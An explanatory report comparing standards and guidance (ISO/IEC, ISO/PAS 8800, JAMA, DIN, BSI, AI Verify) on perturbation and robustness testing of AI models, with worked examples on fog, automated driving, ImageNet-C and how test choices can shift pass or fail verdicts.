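The parameter is visibility, *V*, roughly the distance at which fog leaves 5% of an object's contrast, a convention based on human sight. For an object at distance *d* in even fog,

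share of contrast left = 0.05^(*d* ÷ *V*)

| Visibility | Object at 20 m | Object at 40 m | Object at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 100 m | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 30% | 9% | 1% |

If the road closes below 50 metres, the company has a lower limit for *V* and can test at 50, 100 and 200 metres. It still needs to know how far away the camera has to detect an obstacle, and this depends on the speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the braking rate *a*:

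stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 52 metres from 80 km/h. In the thickest permitted fog, an obstacle keeps a quarter of its contrast at 23 metres and 4% at 52 metres. The company can improve the camera model until it works at 4% contrast, rely on the radar, or make the car slow down. JAMA's criterion applies to collisions, so all three are acceptable.

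Specifying fog by a visibility limit of 50 metres is an improvement on "fog, level 3 of 5", because an assessor can recalculate every number and ask where the 50 metres came from. The appropriate limit may differ between countries, however. German traffic law lowers the speed limit to 50 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres but doesn't close the road, so a car for German roads may need tests in even thicker fog.

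The company could also restrict the operating domain to visibility above 100 metres. This would take thicker fog out of the main test under both ISO/IEC's draft and JAMA's guidance, but JAMA attaches conditions. The car must recognise whether it is inside its operating domain and have a strategy for leaving it safely, and the manufacturer must explain the limits to users. The company would then have to test whether the car can tell 90 metres of visibility from 110, which may be as hard as detecting the obstacle.

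### ISO/PAS 8800: from the car to the AI component

ISO 34502 and JAMA's framework deal mainly with the vehicle, whereas ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the AI inside it. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems. ISO does not promise a test catalogue, explaining that AI has so many applications and changes so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The company has to construct an assurance argument for its own project, which is a structured, evidence-based case that the AI is safe enough.

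Each main clause from the management of AI safety onwards has a part with general requirements, followed by explanation and guidance on methods. All eight annexes are informative, including those on safety-related properties and on typical performance metrics. The matters that affect a perturbation test are spread over several clauses:

| Matter | What the company has to work out |
|---|---|
| Input space | Which inputs the AI system can receive; the company refines this definition as it derives the safety requirements |
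| Robustness | How much disturbance the system has to tolerate, as one of several safety-related properties |
| Thresholds | Which metrics to use and which values to require |
| Test data | What the datasets must contain, with a link between each safety requirement and the matching data requirement |
| Verification | How to test the AI model, the processing before and after it, and the complete AI system |

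No heading in the document names a perturbation family or a severity, and the part on metrics and thresholds is only about a page long. The link between requirements and data is probably the most useful part for an assessor. If a requirement covers fog with visibility down to 50 metres, there has to be a data requirement for such fog, and an assessor can easily see if the data is missing.

ISO leaves hazard analysis to the work on the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and call on a human when they reach their limits. Without those error rates, the company cannot derive a threshold.

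Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to cars with these systems. ISO also considered a second part to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*, but abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026 (ISO stage code 00.98).

### Two attempts to apply it

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm used ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the hands-off system. One requirement is that the module that determines whether the car is on a motorway must lose less than 1% of its accuracy under position errors of up to 5 metres, blurred or noisy camera images, and light to moderate rain or fog. They present this requirement as a proof of concept, and the figures are their own.

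Only the position error has a unit. Assessors could disagree about whether 100 metres of visibility is moderate fog, and the requirement does not specify how much camera noise to add or whether the disturbances should occur together.

The 1% limit may be less strict than it looks. In normal conditions, the module may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, the rate at which it must calculate its confidence, that is one error in 180,000 decisions. A 1% loss in rain would allow about 1,800 errors in the same time. Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible target for the vehicle of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the target allows 0.001 events in that time. If the target also applies in rain, no more than one in 1.8 million errors may lead to an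 undesired event.

That is possible, since errors come in clusters, a single wrong classification may have no effect, and the driver can intervene. But it needs an argument, and none is given for the 1%. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to estimate the risk from extensive tests and tighten the requirements if it exceeds the target. This is a sensible correction, but it makes the first threshold little more than a starting point.

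Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. An error can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a fire. They took their perturbations from ISO 26262, which lists typical sensor faults, such as a stuck signal. They fixed one bit at 0 or 1 in the voltage, current and temperature readings, each stored as a 64-bit number, for a whole discharge of the battery. They did this for 62 of the bits and compared the network's estimates with those from the original data.

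Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest, even though the temperature readings changed the most when bits were stuck at 0. The size of a change to the input was therefore a poor predictor of the resulting error. The effect also depended on the battery's charge. One voltage fault mattered only below a charge of about 44%, and one current fault mainly above 73%, so a test at half charge would have missed both.

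The experiment also shows how a test that looks complete can mislead. Three signals, 62 bits and two kinds of fault give 372 tests. In 24 of these, the fault changes nothing because the bit was already 1. Another 312 target the digits after the leading part of the number, where the effect shrinks quickly from one bit to the next. A company that reported a failure rate over all 372 tests could get a very low figure even if the few faults with large effects were dangerous. Skoglund and colleagues avoided this by plotting each fault separately, and concluded that a simpler monitor needs to catch such errors.

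Both groups followed ISO/PAS 8800 but had to find their perturbations and severities elsewhere. The battery test was more convincing because it used a list of physical faults, while much of the hands-off requirement relies on adjectives.

### Conditions that interact

Deriving disturbances one by one is a weakness because fog, rain, darkness and dirt can occur together. Some of their interactions happen outside the AI model. Rain, for example, reduces contrast and also makes the road slippery. Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h with visibility of 100 metres. On a dry road it stops within 52 metres, and at that distance the formula for fog leaves 21% of an obstacle's contrast. On the most slippery road that JAMA includes, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car needs about 95 metres even if it uses all the available grip, and at that distance only 6% of the contrast is left. (Real rain does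 not follow the formula exactly.) The slippery road therefore makes the camera's task much harder at the same visibility, which tests of the camera model alone would not reveal.

Sensors can also fail together. If, for example, the camera misses 10% of obstacles in rain and the radar misses 5%, then 0.5% of obstacles go undetected by both when their errors are independent. If the radar fails only where the camera also fails, that figure rises to 5%. Separate perturbation tests of the two sensors cannot distinguish these cases, so the company has to expose both to the same rain at the same time.

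JAMA's answer is to test disturbances on top of traffic situations and to combine them according to their mechanisms. It describes 58 basic conflicts between two vehicles, of which 40 remain without intersections, and provides detailed models for 11 sensor disturbances. With three severities each, single disturbances require

40 × 11 × 3 = 1,320 tests

and all pairs of disturbances require

40 × 55 × 9 = 19,800 tests.

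Mechanisms give the company a reason to choose some pairs over others, which ISO/IEC's call for "meaningful combinations" does not. For instance, fog and a dirty windscreen both reduce contrast in the camera image, so together they may cause the camera to fail. But JAMA lists the mechanisms separately for each type of sensor, and the worst combination may involve two types. If low sun blinds the camera while a metal bridge interferes with the radar, neither sensor can compensate for the other. Testers can include such a case in JAMA's tests of the whole system, but they have to identify it themselves.

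### Simulated fog and real fog

Testers cannot schedule fog that limits visibility to 50 metres, and they should not send pedestrians into it in front of an untested car. Most of these tests will therefore run in simulation, where the tester controls visibility exactly but the realism of the fog depends on the program.

A standard formula for fog in a picture is

*I* = *s* × *J* + (1 − *s*) × *A*

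where *J* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog and *s* is the share of contrast left. To use it properly, the program needs the distance to every object, because *s* depends on distance. A simple image filter applies the same value everywhere. With 100 metres of visibility, *s* should be 55% for a sign at 20 metres and 9% for a lorry at 80 metres. A uniform filter at 30% makes the sign too hard to see and the lorry far too easy.

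Even with correct distances, the formula leaves out the glow around headlights, drops on the lens and the camera's automatic exposure. Lidar needs a different model because raindrops can send back echoes that look like objects. Simulating realistic fog for the camera but clear air for the lidar doesn't test how the car combines data from the two sensors in fog.

The guidance covers how to validate simulations and synthetic data. JAMA devotes more than a hundred pages to checking virtual environments, with requirements for each type of sensor and for how well the simulation reproduces each disturbance. But it labels these pages as reference material. ISO puts the qualification of virtual test platforms in an informative annex to ISO 34502. Skoglund and colleagues want companies to validate the whole process that generates synthetic data and to correlate its output with real data.

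A company could do this by placing targets at known distances in real fog, measuring the visibility and then recreating the scene in the simulator. It should compare the model's errors on the two sets of pictures as well as their contrast, because a neural network may react to details that a contrast measurement ignores. If the maximum allowed miss rate is 10%, a model that misses 7% of targets in simulated fog and 12% in real fog would pass in the simulator but fail on the road. With 500 pictures of each kind, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but 50 of each would be too few to tell.

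Real recordings often lack labels, because somebody has to mark every car and pedestrian by hand. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) evaluates perception by how much several models disagree in simulated and real adverse conditions. A company could check whether disagreement rises as fog thickens on the road in the same way as it does in the simulator. This check would miss errors that all the models share, which are likely if they learned from the same sunny photographs.

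The comparison also has to be made near the limits of the operating domain. At 200 metres of visibility, a nearby car keeps most of its contrast, so even a crude simulator may produce the right errors. An assessor should ask for real recordings at 50 metres of visibility, where the company claims its car still works.

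## What each document fixes and what it leaves to the provider or assessor

JAMA explains how carmakers can work out the thickest fog they have to test in, while ISO/IEC's draft only recommends that providers give a reason for the perturbation level they picked. The table below compares the documents on each decision behind a perturbation test.

"Fixed" means that the document settles the matter or, in the last two rows, requires a justification or an independent check. "Must be chosen and justified" means that the provider decides and has to give reasons. "Example only" covers examples and options that a provider can ignore, and "silent" means that there is no rule. An asterisk marks an entry based on a table of contents or a summary, where "silent" is a weaker finding because the full text may contain a rule. A dagger marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

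The labels do not show how binding each document is. For example, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is only a technical report, and Part 3 is still a draft.

| Decision | ISO/IEC Part 1 | ISO/IEC Part 3 (draft) | *DIN SPEC 92001-2* | BSI AIC4 | BSI finance catalogue | Poretschkin and colleagues | JAMA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Example only* | Example only | Must be chosen and justified* | Must be chosen and justified* | Example only* | Example only | Fixed | Must be chosen and justified* |
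| Severities | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified† | Must be chosen and justified* | Silent* | Silent* | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified* |
| Combinations | Silent* | Must be chosen and justified | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* | Example only | Must be chosen and justified | Silent* |
| Sampling | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* | Must be chosen and justified | Silent* | Must be chosen and justified* |
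| Metric | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified | Silent* | Silent* | Example only* | Must be chosen and justified | Fixed | Must be chosen and justified* |
| Threshold | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified | Must be chosen and justified* | Silent* | Silent* | Must be chosen and justified | Fixed | Must be chosen and justified* |
| Timing of the threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed* | Silent* | Silent* | Fixed | Fixed | Silent* |
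| Justification | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed* | Fixed* | Silent* | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed* |
| Independent check | Silent | Silent | Silent* | Fixed* | Example only* | Example only | Silent* | Silent* |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. In the first row, "example only" includes documents that list a few families and also call for the provider to look for others. Poretschkin and colleagues do not mention combined perturbations in their robustness questions, but they suggest dividing the inputs into a grid and checking that every cell contains data. If noise and fog are two axes of that grid, some cells contain both. Their catalogue is more explicit about combinations of ordinary conditions. For a system that sorts apples, real-world tests should, where possible, cover every combination of colour, variety and size, and the provider has to justify any smaller selection.

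### Procedure and content

"Fixed" appears in 13 of the 24 cells in the last three rows, which concern procedure. It appears in only 3 of the 48 cells in the six rows above them, which concern the content of the test, and all 3 are JAMA's. The pattern is similar without the entries marked with an asterisk, with "fixed" in 8 of 11 procedure cells and 3 of 21 content cells.

The count slightly overstates the difference, because the justification row partly repeats the many entries that read "must be chosen and justified". Without that row, "fixed" still appears in 6 of 16 procedural cells, a far higher share than for content. The row on independent checks is an exception to the pattern, since only AIC4 requires one. The documents therefore mostly regulate the order in which a provider works and what it must write down, with far fewer requirements on who verifies the result.

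ISO/IEC's draft describes two ways to find perturbations. A carmaker working top-down, for example, would divide the domain into weather, lighting and road conditions and derive perturbations from each. Working bottom-up, it would collect failures from the field and look for kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of. Either method could lead the carmaker to test in fog, but it could use both and still miss relevant perturbations.

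The most specific "shall" in the draft covers a change of hardware rather than a change to the input. When a developer moves a network to hardware with a different numerical precision, any assessment of that move has to consider, where applicable, how the new arithmetic affects each operation and what happens if the calculations run in a different order. ISO/IEC can be this specific because rounding errors work the same way whatever the network is used for.

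*Lost in Vagueness* separates "robustness of what", meaning the performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", meaning the changes that the system should withstand. ISO/IEC's draft is stricter about the first, since it requires metrics that suit the task and refers providers to separate documents that describe them, but it still leaves a choice of metric. In the paper's examples, a video filter for children needs high precision (few harmful videos among those it lets through), even if it also blocks many harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms in exchange for high recall (few missed shoplifters). A perturbation might reduce one of these metrics and hardly affect the other.

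Regulating procedure is practical because an assessor can check dates and records more easily than whether a severity or threshold was well chosen. A committee writing for every industry at once is even less able than an assessor to judge those choices.

The disadvantage is that results become hard to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues trace this problem to differences in the input changes, their severity, the datasets, the metrics and the acceptance criteria, which are nearly the same items as the first six rows of the table. Two companies could fully follow ISO/IEC's draft and still publish performance drops that a customer cannot meaningfully compare.

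### Named families are mostly examples

Only JAMA has a fixed list in the families row, and it lists ways a sensor can fail, not particular kinds of weather. The other documents either name families as examples or require the provider to identify them through its own analysis. Poretschkin and colleagues state that their list "does not claim to be exhaustive" and expect the provider to explore what else could occur.

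An example can still affect what a provider has to explain. The same catalogue describes adversarial examples as especially relevant for applications with a publicly accessible interface, and gives a surveillance camera in a public space as one example. A company that sells such a camera may leave attacks out of its tests, but it would have trouble explaining why. If the camera hangs in a locked warehouse, the company could easily explain leaving out both attacks and weather, because the camera is in a closed space.

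How much the examples matter therefore depends on the assessor. If the assessor asks about every missing family, the list works almost like a set of requirements, except that the provider can give a good reason instead of running a test. If the assessor doesn't ask, the provider can ignore the list without consequence.

### The provider's choice and the assessor's judgement

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish testing from auditing. A test produces observations about a system under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated goal and spell out the scope and limits of that judgement.

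Under most of the documents in the table, the provider designs the test and gives the assessor the finished design with the reasons for it. The assessor decides whether those reasons are good enough, even if he or she would have run a different test. For example, an assessor might have tested a camera in fog up to level 5, while the provider stopped at level 3. If weather records support that limit, the assessor should accept it. If the provider has only an engineer's opinion, the assessor may reject the limit without having to prove that level 5 would have been right.

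This division of labour favours the provider, which can consider many possible tests and present one. The assessor has to imagine the others and may be unable to run them, because the documents rarely require access to the model.

This pattern has exceptions. Under AIC4 the customer is the judge, and the provider does not set JAMA's pass criterion. According to iason, BSI's finance catalogue allows a bank to assess itself. A bank that does this also judges its own reasons, so it is unlikely to find them inadequate.

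The timing of the assessor's review of the design also matters. Under Part 1, relevant stakeholders can approve the decision criteria after the first step, before anyone has planned a test. Approval is much more useful then than afterwards, because nobody knows yet which choices will help the model. Poretschkin and colleagues refer to "previously established" targets for tests of the complete application, which also suggests setting criteria before testing, although the provider selects which of those targets to apply. The approval in Part 1 is optional, and none of the documents clearly requires an outsider to approve the test design in advance.

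### One model, four verdicts

An invented case shows how far the open choices can change a verdict. A company has a traffic-sign reader that names 94% of signs correctly on clean photographs. The largest drop it permits is 5 points. It applies noise and fog at five levels of severity:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under noise | 93% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 78% | 87.6% |
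| Drop under noise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy under fog | 92% | 89% | 84% | 76% | 65% | 81.2% |
| Drop under fog | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 29 | 12.8 |

The company's records show that 90% of the photographs in use are clean, 8% are noisy and 2% are foggy. It assumes that all five levels are equally likely. It could reach a verdict in any of these ways:

- Noise only, levels 1 to 3: (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.3 points, a pass.
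- Both families, all levels: (32 + 64) ÷ 10 = 9.6 points, a fail.
- The worst single result: 29 points, a fail.
- Weighted by use: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 6.4 + 0.02 × 12.8 = 0.8 points, a pass.

The next table gives the likely response of an assessor who applies each document. It omits the finance catalogue, which is for banks and insurers. "Accept" and "reject" refer to the method, so an assessor can reject a calculation and still agree that the model fails. Other assessors might well disagree with some entries, especially those with an asterisk.

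| Document | Noise only (pass) | All levels (fail) | Worst result (fail) | Weighted by use (pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Accept | Ask for reasons | Accept | Ask for reasons |
| Part 3 (draft) | Ask for reasons | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| *DIN SPEC 92001-2** | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons |
| AIC4* | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Reject | Reject | Ask for reasons | Reject |
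| JAMA | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| ISO/PAS 8800* | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons | Ask for reasons |

An AIC4 auditor could accept all four methods if the provider describes them openly, because the customer has to decide whether the result is good enough. JAMA's criterion rules out using any of the four as the final verdict, because none shows whether the car would avoid a collision.

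The noise-only test leaves out fog, although the company knows that its customers drive in it. Poretschkin and colleagues require a target for each type of disturbance within the application boundary, so the company is missing a required target for fog. ISO/IEC's draft is less clear. A system that passes counts as robust only in the respect tested, so the company could claim robustness to noise without mentioning fog. But the company must also cover as much of the domain as possible, and an assessor should ask why it tested only noise. Under Part 1, the company can state noise as its goal.

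The company can easily manipulate an average over both families and all levels by adding harmless families. Suppose it adds slight brightening and a small rotation, each at five levels, and neither causes any drop. The total is still 96 points, but it is now spread over 20 results, so the mean falls from 9.6 to 4.8 and the model passes. ISO/IEC's draft avoids this by requiring providers to consider each perturbation separately whenever possible. The model then fails on both fog, with a mean drop of 12.8 points, and noise, with 6.4, however many harmless families the company adds.

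Adding families cannot improve the worst single result, but the company can improve it by ending the scale sooner. If it restricts the domain to noise up to level 3 and fog up to level 2, the worst drop is exactly 5 points. That meets the company's own limit but would not satisfy the draft, which requires the drop to be lower than the threshold. Under the other documents, the dispute would be about whether customers ever encounter level 5 fog.

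Weighting by use has a good argument behind it. It gives an overall accuracy of 93.2%, which is the best estimate of how often the reader is right over a year. However, foggy photographs are so rare that they can't decide the verdict. If the reader got every foggy sign wrong, the weighted drop would be

0.08 × 6.4 + 0.02 × 94 = 2.4 points

and the model would still pass. The fog test is then only for show.

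An assessor who applies DIN SPEC 92001-2 would probably consider harm as well as frequency, because DIN wants organisations to develop requirements for their own specific risks. If an error in fog did 18 times as much harm as any other error, the weighted figure would rise to 5.1 and the model would fail. The weights also differ between customers. A customer in a foggy valley who meets fog at 40% of signs would see a drop of 5.6 points. ISO/IEC treat such a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness issue in itself. Their example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women, whose performance can change when 80% of speakers are men.

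### How far the rules narrow the choice

The same figures show how much the procedural rules achieve. Suppose the company starts each scale at level 1, stops wherever it likes, and may leave out one of the two families. That makes 35 possible tests. Adding one rule at a time reduces the number of ways to pass:

| Rule | Possible tests | Tests that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average all results together; one family is enough | 35 | 18 |
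| Average all results together; test both families | 25 | 12 |
| Each family's average must be within 5 points | 25 | 8 |
| Every single result must be within 5 points | 25 | 6 |

With no further rules, the company has about an even chance of passing if it picks a test at random, and it doesn't have to pick at random. Separate results for each family are clearly worth requiring, because they remove a third of the remaining ways to pass and the company already has the data. But even under the strictest rule, the company passes if it stops at level 3 for noise and level 2 for fog. To rule that out, an assessor needs evidence that customers encounter stronger noise or thicker fog.

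The count also assumes that the limit stays at 5 points. Both ISO/IEC and Poretschkin et al. let a provider set different thresholds for different conditions if it can justify them. With limits of 17 points for noise and 30 for fog, the model would pass at every level.

Sampling also adds uncertainty. If the company used 1,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error for a measured drop of 4 points is at least 1.2 points. The reader's true drop at noise level 3 may therefore be above 5 points, and one of the results that helped it pass could be due to luck. None of the documents in the first table is known to set a minimum number of photographs.

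The company can also change what it tests. ISO/IEC accept organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, such as handing control to a human when the system detects a perturbation. If the sign reader switches itself off in fog of level 3 or above and alerts the driver, its accuracy at those levels matters much less. The company then has to measure how reliably it detects the fog, especially at level 3.

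## Whether a common list of perturbations would be better than a choice for each case

In the invented case of the traffic-sign reader, the company could choose from 35 tests, and its model passed about half. If every maker of traffic-sign readers had to apply the same families at the same severities, the company would have only one test, and customers could compare two readers directly. Audits would probably cost less. If twenty suppliers each choose ten families, assessors have to examine 200 justifications, many for the same families, whereas a committee could choose ten families once for all the suppliers.

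ISO/IEC's objection to a universal list does not rule out a list for a single task. Image classification has had such a list since 2019, and its history shows fairly well what a common list can and cannot do.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success and picking favourable results. They programmed 15 corruptions at five severities each and created ImageNet-C by applying all 75 versions to test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

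Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, the tester adds up the error rates *E* at the five severities *s* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) ÷ Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, scored 76.7%.

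A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs, so it compares performance drops. Suppose a new model has an error of 24% on clean photographs and 34, 42, 52, 64 and 78% at five levels of noise (invented figures). For AlexNet, take 44% on clean photographs and 52, 60, 70, 80 and 88% under noise. Then

CE = 270 ÷ 350 = 77%

relative CE = (270 − 5 × 24) ÷ (350 − 5 × 44) = 150 ÷ 130 = 115%

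The new model makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but noise raises its error rate by more points. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern on the real benchmark, with a relative mCE of 105.0%. The choice of metric therefore decided whether ResNet-50 counted as more robust than AlexNet, even though the photographs were identical. A common list has to specify the metric as well as the perturbation families and severities.

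The fixed metric allowed useful comparisons. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had the lower mCE, 73.4%. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen ResNet-50, which performed worse on corrupted images.

### AI Verify: preset tests that the user can change

Two Singaporean authorities launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software, as a pilot in May 2022, and its code has been public since June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* describes 19 preset corruptions that come with the software, each at five severities. They clearly resemble those in ImageNet-C.

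| Group | ImageNet-C | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Rain, fog, snow |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Higher and lower brightness, higher and lower contrast, compression, random tilt, saturation |

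A user supplies a model and labelled photographs, and the software reports accuracy at each severity. Two companies that keep the presets will at least have applied the same corruptions. The examples in Annex A of ISO/IEC's Part 1 don't ensure this, because they are optional.

But a company doesn't have to keep them. The software applies every corruption by default, but AI Verify's *Algorithm*, the documentation for the weather package, explains how to select only some and change their strengths. One sample command runs snow and rain but not fog. Another replaces the preset strengths for snow with three custom values. A company may have a good reason for either change, such as a camera that is never used in fog, but a reader of the results needs to know about the change.

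The software also does not decide whether a model passes. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report on an invented credit model, shows accuracy falling from 50% to 26% on perturbed data. It calls the drop large and recommends improvements, but states no threshold. The report does list how many whole tests the user skipped. If it also listed how many individual corruptions the user skipped and how many severities the user changed, readers could see when a company had adapted the test.

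Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI (in red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave). EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* supports standardised tests because they make results reproducible and comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the same case for images.

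### Conditions that a list misses

Neither list contains low sun, a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, or the bright blobs that headlights leave on a sensor. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions do not include rain either. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* similarly criticizes general image libraries, which can rotate a picture or add noise but do not model the physics of particular sensors. The gap is real, although NRTK has an interest in the argument because it offers a toolkit that simulates such physics.

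The severity levels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the results. ImageNet-C's program draws fog as a random cloud pattern, without using the distance to each object, so fog at level 3 doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that in some collections each step of severity is a fixed change in a program's settings, while in others it is an equal change in how bad the picture looks to people.

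The ranking of models can also change with the severity of a perturbation. *CNS-Bench* (2025) showed this using seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. A customer whose cameras produce images with only slightly low contrast might therefore buy the wrong model based on the average score across severities.

### Training for the list

Hendrycks and Dietterich foresaw that developers would train on the test corruptions, so they discouraged the practice and asked researchers to disclose it. But developers can benefit without training on any corruption on the list, as the 2019 experiment with noise and blur suggested.

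Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied augmentations, the altered copies of images that developers add to their training data. To compare an augmentation with a corruption, they measured what each does to a neural network's internal description of an image. For an alteration *t*,

*f*(*t*) = average over images of (description of the altered image − description of the original)

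The minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption's average *f* to the nearest *f* among many random samples of the augmentation. Only the nearest sample counts because a network can learn from rare examples. In a preliminary experiment, errors under impulse noise stayed low until the training data contained almost none of it.

Mintun and colleagues trained small image classifiers with all 512 possible subsets of nine simple alterations, such as shifting the image or inverting its bright pixels. For 12 of 15 corruptions, but not for brightness, models tended to make fewer errors the closer their training alterations were to the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6). For example, shifting helped against motion blur because several shifted copies laid over each other look like a blurred picture. A rule against training on the listed corruptions would not cover such alterations.

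They then built a second benchmark with ten of 30 new corruptions, choosing those least similar to the ones in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a model with standard training had about the same error on both benchmarks. The table shows the error rates for some of the training methods they compared and each method's improvement over standard training, in percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on the new corruptions |
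|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. On ImageNet-C, where three of the 15 corruptions are noise, it looked as good as AugMix and far better than AutoAugment. On the new corruptions it lost most of its advantage and fell behind AutoAugment. Five other models, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent decline, so Patch Gaussian probably did not decline just because the new corruptions were harder.

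Results on the new benchmark also depended on which corruptions it included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% for standard training.

These networks are now old, and today's models learn from far more varied data, so the figures are best treated as historical. But researchers still have an incentive to train for a benchmark so they can publish better results. The incentive would be stronger if a certificate depended on the list, because a company would need to pass to be allowed to sell its product.

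### What synthetic scores reveal about real conditions

A list that developers train for could still be useful if its scores predicted how models behave in real fog or snow. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as, for example, road, car or person. They scored the models on photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are no help.

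| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to collect photographs in bad weather because the synthetic average is a reliable substitute. This goes too far, since a carmaker that wants to know about fog would learn little from the fog score, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models (0.349²). The average correlation may also be high simply because models that do better on clean photographs tend to do better on every kind of altered photograph. Ruling this out would require comparing performance drops rather than raw scores.

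The result for snow is surprising because the synthetic snow does not look much like real snow. Synthetic frost also predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. An assessor therefore can't judge a perturbation by how realistic it looks.

The choice of perturbation families can reverse a comparison between two systems. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two programs based on neural networks that work out a camera's path from its pictures, as a robot or driverless car might. The test used altered versions of one recorded drive. With simple image filters, DPVO's path was closer to the true one in 30 of 43 comparisons. With more physically realistic effects, such as fog that thickens with distance, DROID-SLAM's was closer in all 33. When two effects were combined, such as rain and changed contrast, DROID-SLAM's was closer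 in 14 of 15.

A supplier of either program could therefore choose a family of perturbations that makes its product look better, which is a reason to have a common list. But if the committee had filled that list with simple filters, every customer would have received the same misleading advice, whereas providers who choose their own tests at least make different mistakes.

Thomas and colleagues also compared these results with real drives. DROID-SLAM was better by 18 metres in synthetic rain and by 16 metres in real rain, and it was slightly better in synthetic fog and on a real winter drive. In evening light, DROID-SLAM was better by 5.5 metres in the synthetic test, but DPVO was better by 10.9 metres on the real drive. The evidence is thin, with one run per synthetic condition and one real drive per type of weather, on different routes. But it fits the finding on segmentation, since altered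 brightness was a poor substitute for darkness in both cases.

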